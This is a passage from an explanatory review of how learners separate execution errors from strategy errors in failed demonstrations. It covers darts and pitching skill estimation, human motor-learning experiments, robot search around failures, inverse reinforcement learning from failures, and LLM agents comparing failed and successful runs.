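| 0 (aims at random) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

If the players aim at random, the miss more likely came from the less accurate one, because he misses three times as often. If they choose sensibly, attempting the throw suggests that the thrower had good reason to trust her accuracy, and the miss was probably an execution error.

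### How well the estimates work

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested JEEDS on simulated players in a one-dimensional version of darts, in which each throw has a new, randomly generated set of rewards. They compared it with simpler methods that make fixed assumptions about the player's choices. One of these uses only the average reward to find the $\sigma$ with which a perfect decision-maker would earn that much. Its estimate converges on the true value when the player does choose perfectly, but if the player has a steady hand and chooses badly, it wrongly attributes the low score to an unsteady hand.

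Another method uses where the darts land and assumes that the player usually aims at one of a few obvious targets. With perfect decision-makers, it needed about a tenth as many throws as the reward method when it gave the list of obvious targets a weight of 99%. It did much worse at 75% or 85%, and nobody can know the right weight in advance.

JEEDS was slower than the best version of this method when the players were perfect, because it first had to learn that they were. It did better when the players' choices were close to random. After 1,000 throws, its error in $\sigma$ was near zero, much lower than that of any other method that had to work without the true targets. One of those less accurate methods was a variant of JEEDS that keeps separate probabilities for $\sigma$ and $\lambda$. A dart that lands far from any sensible target means either a wild throw or a wild choice, and a learner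 that stores the two skills separately can't record which combinations of $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ fit the throws.

The test favoured JEEDS because those players chose their targets by the same formula it uses. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also state that the model assumes that the noise averages zero and is the same for every target, that neither skill changes, and that the player knows how accurate he is.

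The last assumption matters most for attribution. Suppose the 70% player believes that he hits 90% of the time and always aims at A. In the model, a player with his accuracy would pick A at most half the time, so he would aim ten throws in a row at A less than one time in a thousand. A sensible player who hits slightly more than 80% of the time would pick A every time, and she would miss only a little less often than he does. The learner will therefore conclude that he hits more than 80% of the time, and further throws will only strengthen that conclusion. It will label every miss an execution error, although the player's real problem is that he overrates his accuracy.

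The learner also has to know the reward. If the club forbids throws at A and the learner doesn't know the rule, a 90% player who always throws at B will look like a poor decision-maker. The learner can therefore mistake a hidden constraint for a strategy error. A player's overconfidence can similarly be mistaken for bad luck.

### Uneven and changing hands

A real player's darts may scatter more up and down than from side to side, and the scatter can change as the player tires. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) drops the assumptions that the noise is round and constant. It describes the scatter by its vertical spread, its horizontal spread and the correlation between the two. With $\lambda$ that makes four unknowns, and a grid with 33 values for each would have about 1.2 million combinations,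 compared with 1,089 for JEEDS.

Their method, Monte Carlo Skill Estimation (MCSE), keeps only 1,000 combinations of skill levels, called particles. After each throw, it multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that a player with those skills would have produced the throw. From time to time, it draws a new set in which heavily weighted particles appear more often, shifts every particle slightly, and replaces a tenth of them with random ones. The shifts and the random particles let the estimate follow a player whose skill changes.

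In simulated two-dimensional darts, MCSE and JEEDS were scored on how far their estimates of a player's scatter were from the true scatter, with zero meaning identical. After 100 throws, MCSE scored between 1 and 2 on average for every type of player. JEEDS scored about 9 for perfect decision-makers and between 12 and 15 for the others. Both methods scored below 2 for the 14% of players whose scatter was nearly round, as JEEDS assumes.

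When a player's accuracy changed suddenly, the error of MCSE rose and soon fell again, while JEEDS never fully recovered. Gradual change, as when someone tires steadily over an afternoon of demonstrations, was harder. The average error of MCSE rose above 5 and was still rising at the end, though it stayed below that of JEEDS.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald also applied both methods to fastballs that six baseball pitchers threw in 2021. They chose three pitchers who allowed very few walks per inning, a common sign of accuracy, and three who allowed many. They used the estimated scatter to calculate how many pitches aimed at the middle of the strike zone would land inside it.

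| Pitcher | Walks per inning | In the strike zone, JEEDS | In the strike zone, MCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Martin | 0.091 | 63% | 95% |
| Jacob deGrom | 0.124 | 54% | 98% |
| Corey Kluber | 0.128 | 42% | 90% |
| Tucker Davidson | 0.673 | 47% | 95% |
| Jake Diekman | 0.736 | 46% | 63% |
| Tanner Scott | 0.741 | 41% | 90% |

They report that both methods could generally tell the groups apart, since the average spread was lower for the accurate pitchers. For MCSE, however, the two groups have almost the same average without Diekman. The methods also disagree widely about individual pitchers, and nobody knows the pitchers' true scatter, so the data can't settle which method is right. Estimates can be checked for simulated players, whose true target and true $\sigma$ are known, but neither is on record for real demonstrators.

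Nieves-Rivera continued this work in a thesis, *Decision-making and execution skill estimation in continuous action space domains* (2025), which adds a preliminary study of how useful such estimates are in practice.

### How people explain their own misses

A person who misses knows roughly what she was trying to do, which is evidence no recording contains. *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* (Therrien and Wong, 2022) reviews research on a signal called the sensory prediction error, the difference between how a movement was expected to feel and look and how it actually did. The brain derives the expectation from a copy of its own command to the muscles, probably in the cerebellum. Someone who reaches accurately for the wrong place misses the goal but gets no sensory prediction error. In principle, this lets her tell a bad choice from a bad movement.

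*Credit assignment in movement-dependent reinforcement learning* (McDougle, Boggess and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people use such information. Sixty participants chose between two targets 600 times, earning 1 to 100 points whenever the chosen target gave a reward. The two targets always had the same average value, but one gave small rewards often and the other gave large rewards rarely. The targets swapped these roles several times.

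The same fixed schedule decided the outcomes for every participant. One group of 20 chose by pressing a key, and the instructions explained that they had no control over whether a target paid. A second group reached for the target with a hidden hand, and a cursor showed where the reach had ended. The computer shifted the cursor slightly whenever a reach would have contradicted the schedule, and these participants believed that they had caused their own misses.

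People who pressed keys strongly preferred the safe target, while those who saw their reaches miss preferred the risky one. A third group, which reached without seeing a cursor, had no clear preference. So people were more willing to choose a target again after a miss if the miss looked like a reaching error.

McDougle and colleagues explain this with a small change to a standard learning rule. A person holds an estimate $V$ of what a target is worth and moves it towards the reward $r$ after each try, but at different rates after hits and misses:

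$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha_{\text{hit}}(r-V)\ \text{ after a hit},\qquad V\leftarrow V+\alpha_{\text{miss}}(r-V)\ \text{ after a miss}$$

Suppose a target is estimated to be worth 40 points and then yields nothing. If the learning rate after a miss, $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$, is 0.5, the estimate falls to 20. If it is 0.1, the estimate falls only to 36, which amounts to attributing most of the failure to the movement. The fitted $\alpha_{\text{miss}}$ was high for the people who pressed keys and low for those who saw their reaches miss. An alternative model, which tracks the chance of a hit separately from the size of the reward, fitted the other two groups better.

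Forgiving a miss had no downside in this experiment because both targets were worth the same. In the game with A and B, a 70% player who blames every miss on a bad throw will keep aiming at A and earn 1 point per throw instead of 4. So although a player is best placed to recognise his own execution errors, he can misuse the label by failing to notice that they happen often enough to make his plan a bad one.

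A second experiment, with 40 people, tested whether the effect depends on what participants believe. Half of those who reached for the target were told that they had no control over where the cursor landed, and they still preferred the risky target. McDougle and colleagues concluded that the process is automatic. Parvin, McDougle and colleagues later compared this explanation with one based on people's sense of control, and favored the second in *Credit Assignment in a Motor Decision Making Task Is Influenced by Agency and Not Sensory Prediction Errors* (2018).

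The third experiment in the 2016 paper compared ten people whose cerebellum had degenerated with ten healthy people of similar age. The patients preferred the safe target in all three conditions, as if they blamed the target for every miss. In a planned comparison, the groups differed significantly in the condition with the cursor. But the overall test of whether the conditions affected the groups differently was not significant ($P=0.23$), so the evidence that the cerebellum supplies the missing signal is suggestive at best. Another explanation, which McDougle and colleagues mention, is that people who often miss in daily life may reasonably prefer safe choices.

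### Deliberate variation and tremor

Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian (2015), in *Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance between exploration and motor noise*, look at a finer division, within a single movement. Someone who is learning a new reach varies it on purpose to find out what works, and her hand also varies it without her intending to. In their model, the direction of a reach on trial $t$ is

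$$y_t=x_t+e_t+m_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the direction she currently thinks is right, $e_t$ is deliberate exploration and $m_t$ is motor noise. She is aware of $e_t$ but not of $m_t$. After a success, she adds the exploration to her estimate, so $x_{t+1}=x_t+e_t$. After a failure, she leaves the estimate unchanged.

Suppose a learner thinks a reach of 5° is right, tries 2° more, and motor noise adds another 3°. The reach goes to 10° and succeeds, so she moves her estimate to 7°. On another trial, she tries 2° less than 5° and motor noise adds 6°. The reach goes to 9° and also succeeds, but now she moves her estimate to 3°, which is the wrong direction. The larger the motor noise, the more often success rewards a deliberate change in the wrong direction.

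Therrien and colleagues tested 12 patients with cerebellar damage and 12 healthy people of similar age. Each participant reached 10 cm towards a target without seeing their hand and learned only whether the reach had succeeded. To succeed, they gradually had to aim further to one side, up to 15°. A reach counted as a success if it went further that way than the average of their last ten, up to a limit. The patients succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 73% for the matched group and 76% for a group of young people.

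The researchers fitted the model to each person's reaches and found that the patients had more motor noise than either healthy group but explored about as much as people their own age. The patients also kept what they had learned after the feedback stopped. Therrien and colleagues conclude that the learning mechanism was intact but that noise made it less effective. Not everyone accepts noise as the whole explanation. *Beyond Motor Noise* (2019) is a commentary on other possible causes, and Therrien and Wong report later evidence that patients also explore less after a failure.

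This experiment suggests a way to tell intended from unintended variation without knowing where the person aimed. Deliberate changes that succeed carry over into the next reach, but tremor does not. If a demonstrator lifts the cup a little higher, succeeds, and keeps lifting it higher, she probably meant to. The model fit acceptably for 30 of the 34 people whom Therrien and colleagues modelled. But it relied on several hundred attempts per person, far more than a robot usually gets from a teacher.

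People can also work out which property of a movement lowered their reward, even from a single score. In *Credit Assignment during Movement Reinforcement Learning* (Dam, Kording and Wei, 2013), 16 people tried to draw invisible curves and were paid up to 50 cents depending on how close they came. Each curve had a direction and a curvature. For half the participants, direction counted for 80% of the score and curvature for 20%, and for the other half the weights were reversed. Nobody was told the weights. After 25 tries at a curve, people's best attempts earned 45.6 cents on average. Participants corrected the more heavily weighted property two to three times as fast as the other.

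When direction dominated, the average errors in direction and curvature both settled at 0.23, on a scale where errors usually lie between 0 and 1. When curvature dominated, people largely neglected direction, and after 25 tries their average error was still 0.48 in direction, compared with 0.15 in curvature. A learner that took these final movements as the intended ones would copy a direction that was well off only because the person had little reason to fix it.

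### Searching around a failed attempt

Estimating a demonstrator's skill takes many observations and a known reward. A robot with two failed attempts and no known reward can still make progress if it assumes that the demonstrator had roughly the right idea. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) builds a method on this assumption and gives three reasons why failures are useful. A failure shows one movement that doesn't work and roughly what the person thought would work, and the differences between several failures suggest how widely to search.

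Their robot first fits a mixture of bell curves to the failed attempts, which gives a probability for each speed at each position of the arm. With successful demonstrations, it would simply move at the average speed. With failures, the average is suspect, so Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve with what they call a Donut distribution, a wide bell curve with a narrower one subtracted from it:

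$$D(x)=2\,\mathcal N\!\big(x\mid\mu,\Sigma/r_\alpha^2\big)-\mathcal N\!\big(x\mid\mu,\Sigma/r_\beta^2\big),\qquad r_\alpha<r_\beta$$

Both curves are centred on $\mu$, the average of the failed attempts. The subtraction lowers the probability there and leaves it higher on either side. The robot then moves at a speed where the probability peaks.

An exploration parameter between 0 and 1 sets the size of the hole. At 0, the distribution is close to an ordinary bell curve and the robot copies the demonstrator. At 1, the probability at the centre is zero and the peaks lie as far out as the designer allows. Grollman and Billard calculate the parameter as $1-1/(1+v)$, where $v$ is the variance of the attempts at that point in the movement, so the robot stays close to the attempts where they agree and tries something further away where they differ.

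For example, suppose the failed attempts pass a certain point at 50 cm/s on average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm/s. If the maximum distance is three standard deviations, the robot will try speeds of about 20 or 80 cm/s. If the standard deviation is only 0.3 cm/s, it will stay very close to 50 cm/s. The exploration parameter depends on the units. A variance of 100 with speed in cm/s becomes 0.01 in m/s, which lowers the parameter from 0.99 to 0.01, so someone must choose a scale that suits the task.

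After each failed try, the robot adds the new attempt to its model and searches again. Grollman and Billard tested this on two tasks that need the right speed at the right moment. The robot had to flip a foam block so that it stood on end, and launch a ball from a catapult into a basket. For each set of demonstrations, members of their laboratory guided the arm by hand through two failed attempts. The robot received no score for its tries. It succeeded after an average of 4.2 trials for the block, over ten sets, and 6.7 for the basket, over three sets.

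They then gave the robot a score for each trial and compared the method with PoWER, an established technique that averages the settings of earlier trials, weighted by their scores, and adds random variation. The table gives the mean number of trials needed to succeed, with the reported spread.

| Task | Donut | PoWER | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the block | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 5.2 ± 3.11 |
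| Ball in the basket | 7.67 ± 0.58 | 11.00 ± 5.29 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

Grollman and Billard concede that the differences between the averages may not be significant, and point instead to how consistent their method was. The scores didn't help the method, which had needed about as many trials without them. In these two tasks the arm moved at a single joint, so a search on either side of the failures had few options.

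### When the search has more room

With more dimensions, the method ran into trouble. The robot soon reached positions that no demonstrator had visited, where the model had nothing to go on. Two neighbouring Donuts could also overlap, so that the raised rim of one filled the hole of the other and made a known failure more likely again. Grollman and Billard therefore moved the search from speeds to the settings of a whole attempt, and used a single bell curve with a hole at each of the $K$ failures:

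$$P(x)\propto\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_0,\Sigma_0)\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Big(1-e^{-\frac12(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)}\Big)$$

The factor for each failure is zero at that failure and close to one far from it. The factors are multiplied, so their product is zero at every failure.

Grollman and Billard collected failures from six people who either played simulated minigolf, choosing the ball's position and the speed and angle of the shot, or searched for a single correct point in an abstract version of the task. When many settings led to success, all the search methods did about equally well. The table shows how many tries each method needed on one of the harder tasks, which had only one correct point. Grollman and Billard say these are bad results, chosen to illustrate the difficulty.

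| Person (failed attempts) | Bell curve around the last failure | Bell curve around all failures | Holes with varying widths | Holes of equal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (7) | 335 | 3,356 | 4,331 | 6,547 |
| G (8) | 64,756 | 13,000 | 176,828 | 274,418 |
| D (9) | 45 | 147 | 83 | 80 |
| M (18) | 420 | 1,061 | 597 | 759 |
| J (29) | 198 | 60 | 56 | 59 |
| K (33) | 51 | 446 | 187 | 135 |

Searching around the person's last attempt needed the fewest tries for four of the six people and did best across all the experiments. People improve as they go, so the latest failure tends to be the closest to success. Knowing the order of the attempts helped more than carefully accounting for where the failures lay. For person G, though, even the best method needed 13,000 tries, too many for a physical robot.

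### What a cluster of failures means

Grollman and Billard trace the trouble to the fact that many attempts close together can have two explanations. The person may believe that success is near, in which case the robot should search there, or she may have tried everything in that area, in which case it should search elsewhere. They gave later attempts more weight to try to separate the two cases, but this did not solve the problem.

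The model of Archibald and Nieves-Rivera suggests another reading. If a player aims at the right point and her hand scatters the darts evenly around it, every dart may miss even though the centre of the cluster is where she should aim. A robot with a steady hand should then go straight to the average, which is where the Donut puts its hole. Grollman and Billard reject the average because it makes sense only if the failures lie evenly around success, which they regard as a very strong assumption. Their objection is fair when both failed shots at the basket fell short, but wrong when one fell short and the other went too far.

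The direction of each miss would distinguish these two cases, but the robot in the first experiments was told only that the attempts had failed. Grollman and Billard propose that a person grade each of the robot's tries as "better", "worse" or "no change". Such grades would also help with a cluster that the person has exhausted, since tries inside it would stop improving.

Wide variation between attempts is ambiguous too. Grollman and Billard treat it as a sign that the demonstrator was unsure, so their method searches more widely where the attempts vary more. But in a study by Dam and colleagues, people drawing invisible curves were careless about direction when it hardly affected their pay. If a demonstrator's attempts vary for that reason, the robot will concentrate its search on a property that makes little difference.

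This assumes that the demonstrator's basic idea was sound. The foam block can't be lifted upright while the arm stays in contact with it, so the arm has to throw it into position. Someone who doesn't realise this might try to lift the block slowly, in much the same way each time. Because the attempts agree, the Donut would keep the robot close to them, and the robot would keep trying to lift the block slowly.

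## Wrong strategy: comparing failures with successes and modelling the planner

A robot that keeps trying slow lifts on the foam block needs to see an attempt that works. Suppose ten slow lifts fail and then someone flicks the block upright. If all eleven attempts began with the same grip, the grip probably didn't cause the failures. The robot should suspect the speed, because that changed.

A bad plan can succeed by luck, so the learner has to compare how often each feature occurs among the successes and among the failures. Mistakes in sorting the demonstrations into these two groups also affect the comparison. For example, if carrying a cup over a laptop was forbidden, but those demonstrations count as successes because nothing spilled, the learner will treat the forbidden route as acceptable.

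### Which features differ

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) first ask whether a failed trajectory was entirely wrong or nearly right except for one feature. A feature is anything the learner can count along a trajectory, such as whether a robot reached its target or touched a person. A learner that rejects everything in a failed attempt will also avoid the target, because many failed attempts reach it.

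Their method writes the reward as a weighted sum of the features. Each feature has a weight learned from the successes, as in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, plus a weight learned from the failures. The failure weight of feature $k$ is

$$w_k^F=\frac{\mu_k^{\pi}-\tilde\mu_k^{F}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\tilde\mu_k^F$ is the feature's average count in the failed demonstrations, and $\mu_k^{\pi}$ is its average count when the learner's current policy starts from the same places. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the failures get.

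Suppose $\lambda = 1$, the successful attempts always reach the target and never touch anyone, and the failed ones reach the target 90% of the time and touch a person 80% of the time. Once the policy matches the successes, the weight for reaching the target is $1.0-0.9=0.1$ and the weight for touching a person is $0-0.8=-0.8$, so most of the blame falls on touching a person.

This works only if the policy already resembles the successes. An untrained policy that reaches the target 20% of the time would give reaching the target a weight of $0.2-0.9=-0.7$. Shiarlis and colleagues found that the weights could oscillate. To steady them, they start with a large $\lambda$, so that the failures hardly count, and lower it in each round.

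They tested the method in a simulated grid where a robot heads for a target while an obstacle moves about. They generated the successes and the failures from two policies with different aims, in three combinations:

| Scenario | Aim in the successes | Aim in the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle |
| Overlapping | Reach the target, avoid the obstacle | Hit the obstacle, reach the target |
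| Complementary | Reach the target | Hit the obstacle |

The overlapping scenario tests their opening question, because the failed demonstrations handle the target correctly and the obstacle incorrectly. The learner still headed for the target, and it did better at the real task than a learner that saw only the successes, as it did in the other two scenarios. In the complementary scenario, where the successes gave no information about the obstacle, it also hit the obstacle less.

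The advantage of including failures lasted when Shiarlis and colleagues raised the number of starting positions in the successes from 5 to 2,000 and kept only 5 for the failures. Their plots of the learned rewards suggest why. The reward learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle, since successful robots never go there, but adding failures made it drop sharply there.

For a test on real movements, they recorded 47 runs in which an expert steered a telepresence robot towards one person while avoiding another. For safety, they staged 59 failures in a simulator, driving the robot into people, following them or parking next to them. Nobody knew the true reward, so they fitted one reward to each set by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, treated both rewards as the truth, and generated new attempts from them. Their method recovered the "good" reward better than ordinary inverse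 reinforcement learning did. This shows that the method can recover a reward like those that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning produces, but they did not test the recovered reward on a robot moving among people.

All the failures in the navigation tests came from a program or a person aiming to fail, so they differed from the successes about as much as possible. The learned weights are also penalties rather than constraints, so a large enough reward for speed would outweigh the −0.8 for touching someone.

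### Failures that almost worked

People who are trying to succeed produce failures that look much more like successes. Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that failures and successes usually differ "only at a few critical points". In grasping, a failed attempt is often sound until the last few steps, when the fingers close slightly off a stable grip.

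Their method compares candidate rewards and gives each one a probability:

$$P(r\mid D,F)\propto P(r)\,\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{D\cup F}Q(s,a;r)+\beta\big[\text{sim}_D(r)-\text{sim}_F(r)\big]\Big)$$

$D$ is the set of successes and $F$ the set of failures. $Q(s,a;r)$ is how valuable a demonstrated action would be if $r$ were the true reward. The sum runs over every step of every attempt, including the failed ones, so the method counts a failed attempt as evidence of what the person wanted. The bracket then corrects for the failures. It takes the similarity between the choices $r$ would lead to and those in the successes, and subtracts the similarity to those in the failures. The bracket is zero for a reward whose policy resembles both equally because it only captures the reach towards the object.

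Participants controlled a simulated two-armed robot with virtual-reality controllers, and a physics engine judged each grasp. Of 120 attempts at a block, 33 failed, and of 120 at a mug, 44 failed. The researchers measured each learner's error as the difference between the reward its movements earned and the reward successful people earned. With two successes for every failure, the new method's error was 0.72% for the block and 2.44% for the mug. The older Bayesian method it extends, which learned from the successes alone, had errors of 7.15% and 8.42%. The best competing method, which also accepts imperfect demonstrations, had errors of 1.15% and 5.19%.

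Xie and colleagues scored these results with a reward they defined themselves. The reward is higher when the robot goes where people went in successful demonstrations, and it gives the most weight to ending where they ended. A learner that found a different but equally firm grip would score badly, and neither of their two measures includes how often the robot held on to the object.

The method doesn't try to explain why the person gripped the mug badly. Her hand may have wobbled, or she may have thought the rim would hold. The reason makes little difference here, because a grip that slips is bad either way. It would matter in darts, where a dart can land in a bad spot even though the player aimed at the right one.

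### Where two runs part

Software agents that use a language model can attempt the same task many times and leave a written record of each attempt. Researchers can therefore give a failed run and a successful one to another language model and have it find the step where the two runs diverged.

In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare failures with successes to write notes for later attempts. One kind of note is a decision rule. When a type of task has produced both successes and failures, the model must find the earliest decision where they diverged, say what each agent did there, and state a general rule that explains the difference.

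In one shopping task, five versions of an agent had to buy pillow covers on a simulated website. All five found the right product, opened its "Features" tab and clicked "Buy Now" there, which is an invalid action. Four of them kept clicking until their 15 steps ran out. The fifth went back to the main product page and completed the purchase in nine steps. A reader who had only a failed run would probably blame the invalid click, but the successful run contains the same click, so the mistake was not going back.

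In 134 simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 75.4% of the time without notes, 91.0% with only decision rules, and 97.0% with only standard procedures, which the model had drawn from successful runs alone. In 100 shopping tasks, it succeeded 30% of the time without notes, 32% with decision rules, 34% with procedures and 42% with all four kinds of note that the method produces. On both benchmarks, copying what the successes had in common helped more than studying how the failures differed from them. The figures with notes are inflated because they are the best of several rounds on the same tasks. The 91.0% also can't be attributed entirely to comparing failures with successes, because the model wrote some of the decision rules from failures or successes alone.

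Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Feedback*, select more carefully which runs to compare. Their agent tries each task eight times, and they score each run by its outcome, length, invalid or repeated actions, and how early the first error came. A language model then reads the best success, the mildest failure and the worst failure, and looks for the earliest critical mistake or divergence that made the later failure likely. Across three benchmarks, agents with the resulting notes succeeded 85.33% of the time with one language model and 84.96% with another. The best earlier method reached 80.83% and 76.41%, and agents without notes 58.20% and 57.27%. Zhang and colleagues did not test their method with only the search for the divergence removed, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from that search.

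Both teams measured whether the notes improved later attempts. Neither checked whether the step that the model named had caused the failure.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran such a check on a closely related judgement. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent on tasks that it sometimes solved, restored the agent to many points along each run, and let it continue repeatedly from each one. The share of continuations that succeeded estimates the chance of success after each step, and a step that caused the failure should lower it. Four language models had each read the transcripts and marked the first mistake. For 107 of their 162 labels, the chance of success did not fall at the marked step. Only 7 labels were on the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

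The result shows that a plausible first mistake is often one from which the agent would usually recover. It is not direct evidence against comparing failures with successes, because these models read one run at a time. Shen and colleagues probed most marked steps with about 16 continuations before and after, which was too few to detect a small drop in the chance of success but enough to detect a large one. Only 4 of the 95 steps they probed showed a drop of 0.2 or more. The problem also arose with a human annotator, as the chance of success did not fall at 5 of the 10 steps they probed for that annotator.

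*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step without using the word "mistake", as the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success. This works for an agent that always behaves the same way. But an agent that succeeds half the time by chance will often succeed when rerun from its first step, so a single lucky rerun would identify that step as decisive.

### What counts as parting

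Two runs of the same agent usually differ almost at once. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares ten runs on each of 100 tasks with four language models. By the second step, pairs of runs agreed at a rate of 0.27 for the least consistent model and 0.74 for the most consistent. But agreement at that step predicted failure only slightly better than chance. For example, one run may look for a mug in the cupboard first while another starts with the sink, and both may find it.

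One remedy is to look for the last state that the failed and successful runs shared. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten websites that record exactly which page an agent is on and what it has learned there. If two runs reach the same state by different routes, the difference in route does not explain why one later failed. After the last shared state, they distinguish failed agents that take a wrong branch, finish too early or miss the point at which they should have finished. For most of the six agents they tested, the wrong branch usually began when the agent opened the wrong item's page.

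This works only if the state includes everything that can affect the outcome. If an agent with 15 steps uses six on a detour, it returns to the same page with a smaller chance of success, and a record of pages alone won't show the lost steps. The method also needs runs that reach exactly the same state. Two people carrying cups never do, so a robot would need a rule for how close is close enough, and a loose rule would treat a cup beside the laptop and a cup above it as the same state.

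When an agent gets stuck repeating the same actions, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the entry into the loop as the key decision, not the repetitions. That matches the pillow covers, where the first click on the wrong tab was harmless and the second one began the loop.

### Differences that come together

A comparison can mislead when the successes and failures come from different situations. Hard tasks, for example, produce both long runs and failures, so longer failed runs don't show that agents fail by going on too long. Earlier work on coding agents found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. But when *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents within the same tasks, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

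Even this comparison holds only the task constant. Different agents produced the successes and the failures, and better agents may take more steps, for example to test their work. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task. For a household robot, that would mean comparing the same person's crossings with the same cup, with and without spills.

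Holding the situation constant doesn't separate features that always occur together, like the phone call and the short cut over the laptop. Suppose the robot among people also passed on the left and moved fast in the 80% of failed attempts in which it touched someone, and did neither in the successes. The method of Shiarlis and colleagues then gives all three features a failure weight of −0.8. In a corridor, the robot might have to choose between passing a person quickly on the left without touching her and passing slowly on the right while brushing against her. The penalty is 1.6 for the quick pass, which has two harmless features, and 0.8 for the slow one, so the failure weights favour brushing against her.

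More varied successes would correct the weights. If half of the successful attempts were fast, the weight for speed would shrink to $0.5-0.8=-0.3$, and if 80% passed on the left, the weight for passing on the left would be zero. The weight for touching a person would stay at −0.8. The most useful successes are therefore those that resemble the failures in everything except the cause of failure.

Comparable successes may be missing for practical reasons. In the telepresence data, every success came from a real robot and every failure from a simulator, so any quirk of the simulator that affects the features, such as how sharply the robot turns, appears only in the failures. The features described positions and directions relative to the target and the person, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out.

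The comparison can also be inconclusive. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) instructs a language model to answer "no systematic difference" when a pair of runs doesn't support a causal difference between them. Zhu and colleagues have the model check whether each rule would still hold if every object in the house were somewhere else. This removes coincidental rules, such as "nothing can be put in cupboard 6", but a general habit that happens to accompany failure could still pass.

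### Planning too few steps ahead

A clean comparison of a failure with a success shows which decision was bad, but not why a sensible demonstrator made it. Without that reason, the learner may misread everything else she did. If the learner assumes that she plans perfectly, it has to conclude that she wanted the outcome she got. A model of the demonstrator can instead explain the bad decision by a limit on her planning.

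*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann, Silver and colleagues, 2020) models a person as a planner who searches ahead for a limited time, acts on the best partial plan found, and then searches again. An observer simulates many such planners with different goals and gives more weight to those whose moves match the person's. The model that Alanqary and colleagues used for the figure in the maze includes the same kind of limit on search.

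In a simplified version, the person looks exactly $n$ steps ahead and guesses the rest:

$$V_0(s)=h(s),\qquad V_n(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big]$$

$V_n(s)$ is how good state $s$ looks to her, and $h(s)$ is a rough guess at the state's value, such as the negative straight-line distance to the goal.

Suppose someone is carrying coffee to a desk at the far end of an office. The direct corridor is blocked by a locked door six steps in, and a longer corridor goes around it. She knows the door is locked but plans only four steps ahead, so the direct corridor looks better and she enters it. After two steps, the door comes within her planning range and she turns back. Someone who planned ten steps ahead would take the longer corridor from the start.

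A person who wrongly believes that the door is open also enters the corridor, but she walks up to the door and tries the handle. The place where the person turns round therefore helps to distinguish a short search from a false belief. Neither person wanted to be in the corridor, so a learner with a better planner or a better map should keep the person's goal and replace the route. A learner that assumes a perfect planner may infer that the person likes the corridor, and use the same route when it delivers coffee.

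We can estimate how far ahead a demonstrator looks from several attempts. If she avoids corridors with a locked door three steps in but enters those with a door five steps in, she looks three or four steps ahead. This estimate depends on the assumption that her limit stays the same across attempts. Someone who forgot about the door and remembered it after two steps would have left the same trajectory as someone who couldn't look far enough ahead.

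### Planning with the wrong facts

A person can also plan flawlessly with a wrong idea of how the world responds. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model a demonstrator whose actions are close to the best ones in the world as she imagines it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{\hat Q(s,a)}$$

$\hat Q$ is the value of an action, calculated with the demonstrator's beliefs $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ about what each action leads to instead of the true probabilities.

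The driver and the tree show how this can separate a strategy error from an execution error. Suppose she is driving at 20 m/s with the worn brakes, which slow the car at 5 m/s² instead of 8. She starts to brake 25 m from the tree and hits it. Perhaps she believes that her brakes are good, in which case 25 m is exactly the right distance. Or she knows about the brakes and meant to start at 40 m, but her foot came down 0.75 seconds late. A single attempt fits both explanations. If she plans to stop just in time, the explanations come apart at other speeds:

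| Speed | Starts to brake if she believes the brakes are good | Starts to brake if she knows they are worn but reacts 0.75 s late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m from the tree | 2.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 25 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 67.5 m |

A driver's false belief about her brakes shifts her braking point in proportion to the square of her speed, while a late reaction shifts it in proportion to the speed itself. A learner with attempts at several speeds can estimate both her belief and her reaction delay and see which one is off. It has to collect those attempts before she learns from her collisions, since a collision will probably change what she believes about her brakes.

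The calculation also depends on knowing that she wanted to stop. If her goal is unknown, Rawat and Rust's count of unknowns applies again, and a strange goal with true beliefs can fit her actions as well as a normal goal with false ones. Reddy, Dragan and Levine avoid this problem by learning a person's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then using those beliefs to work out what she wants in other tasks. In simulations and a study with 12 participants, this method identified people's intentions more accurately than assuming that they understood the world correctly.

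It also requires the demonstrator to hold the same beliefs in both sets of tasks. A driver who misjudges her brakes on a dry road may judge them correctly on ice because she takes more care there.

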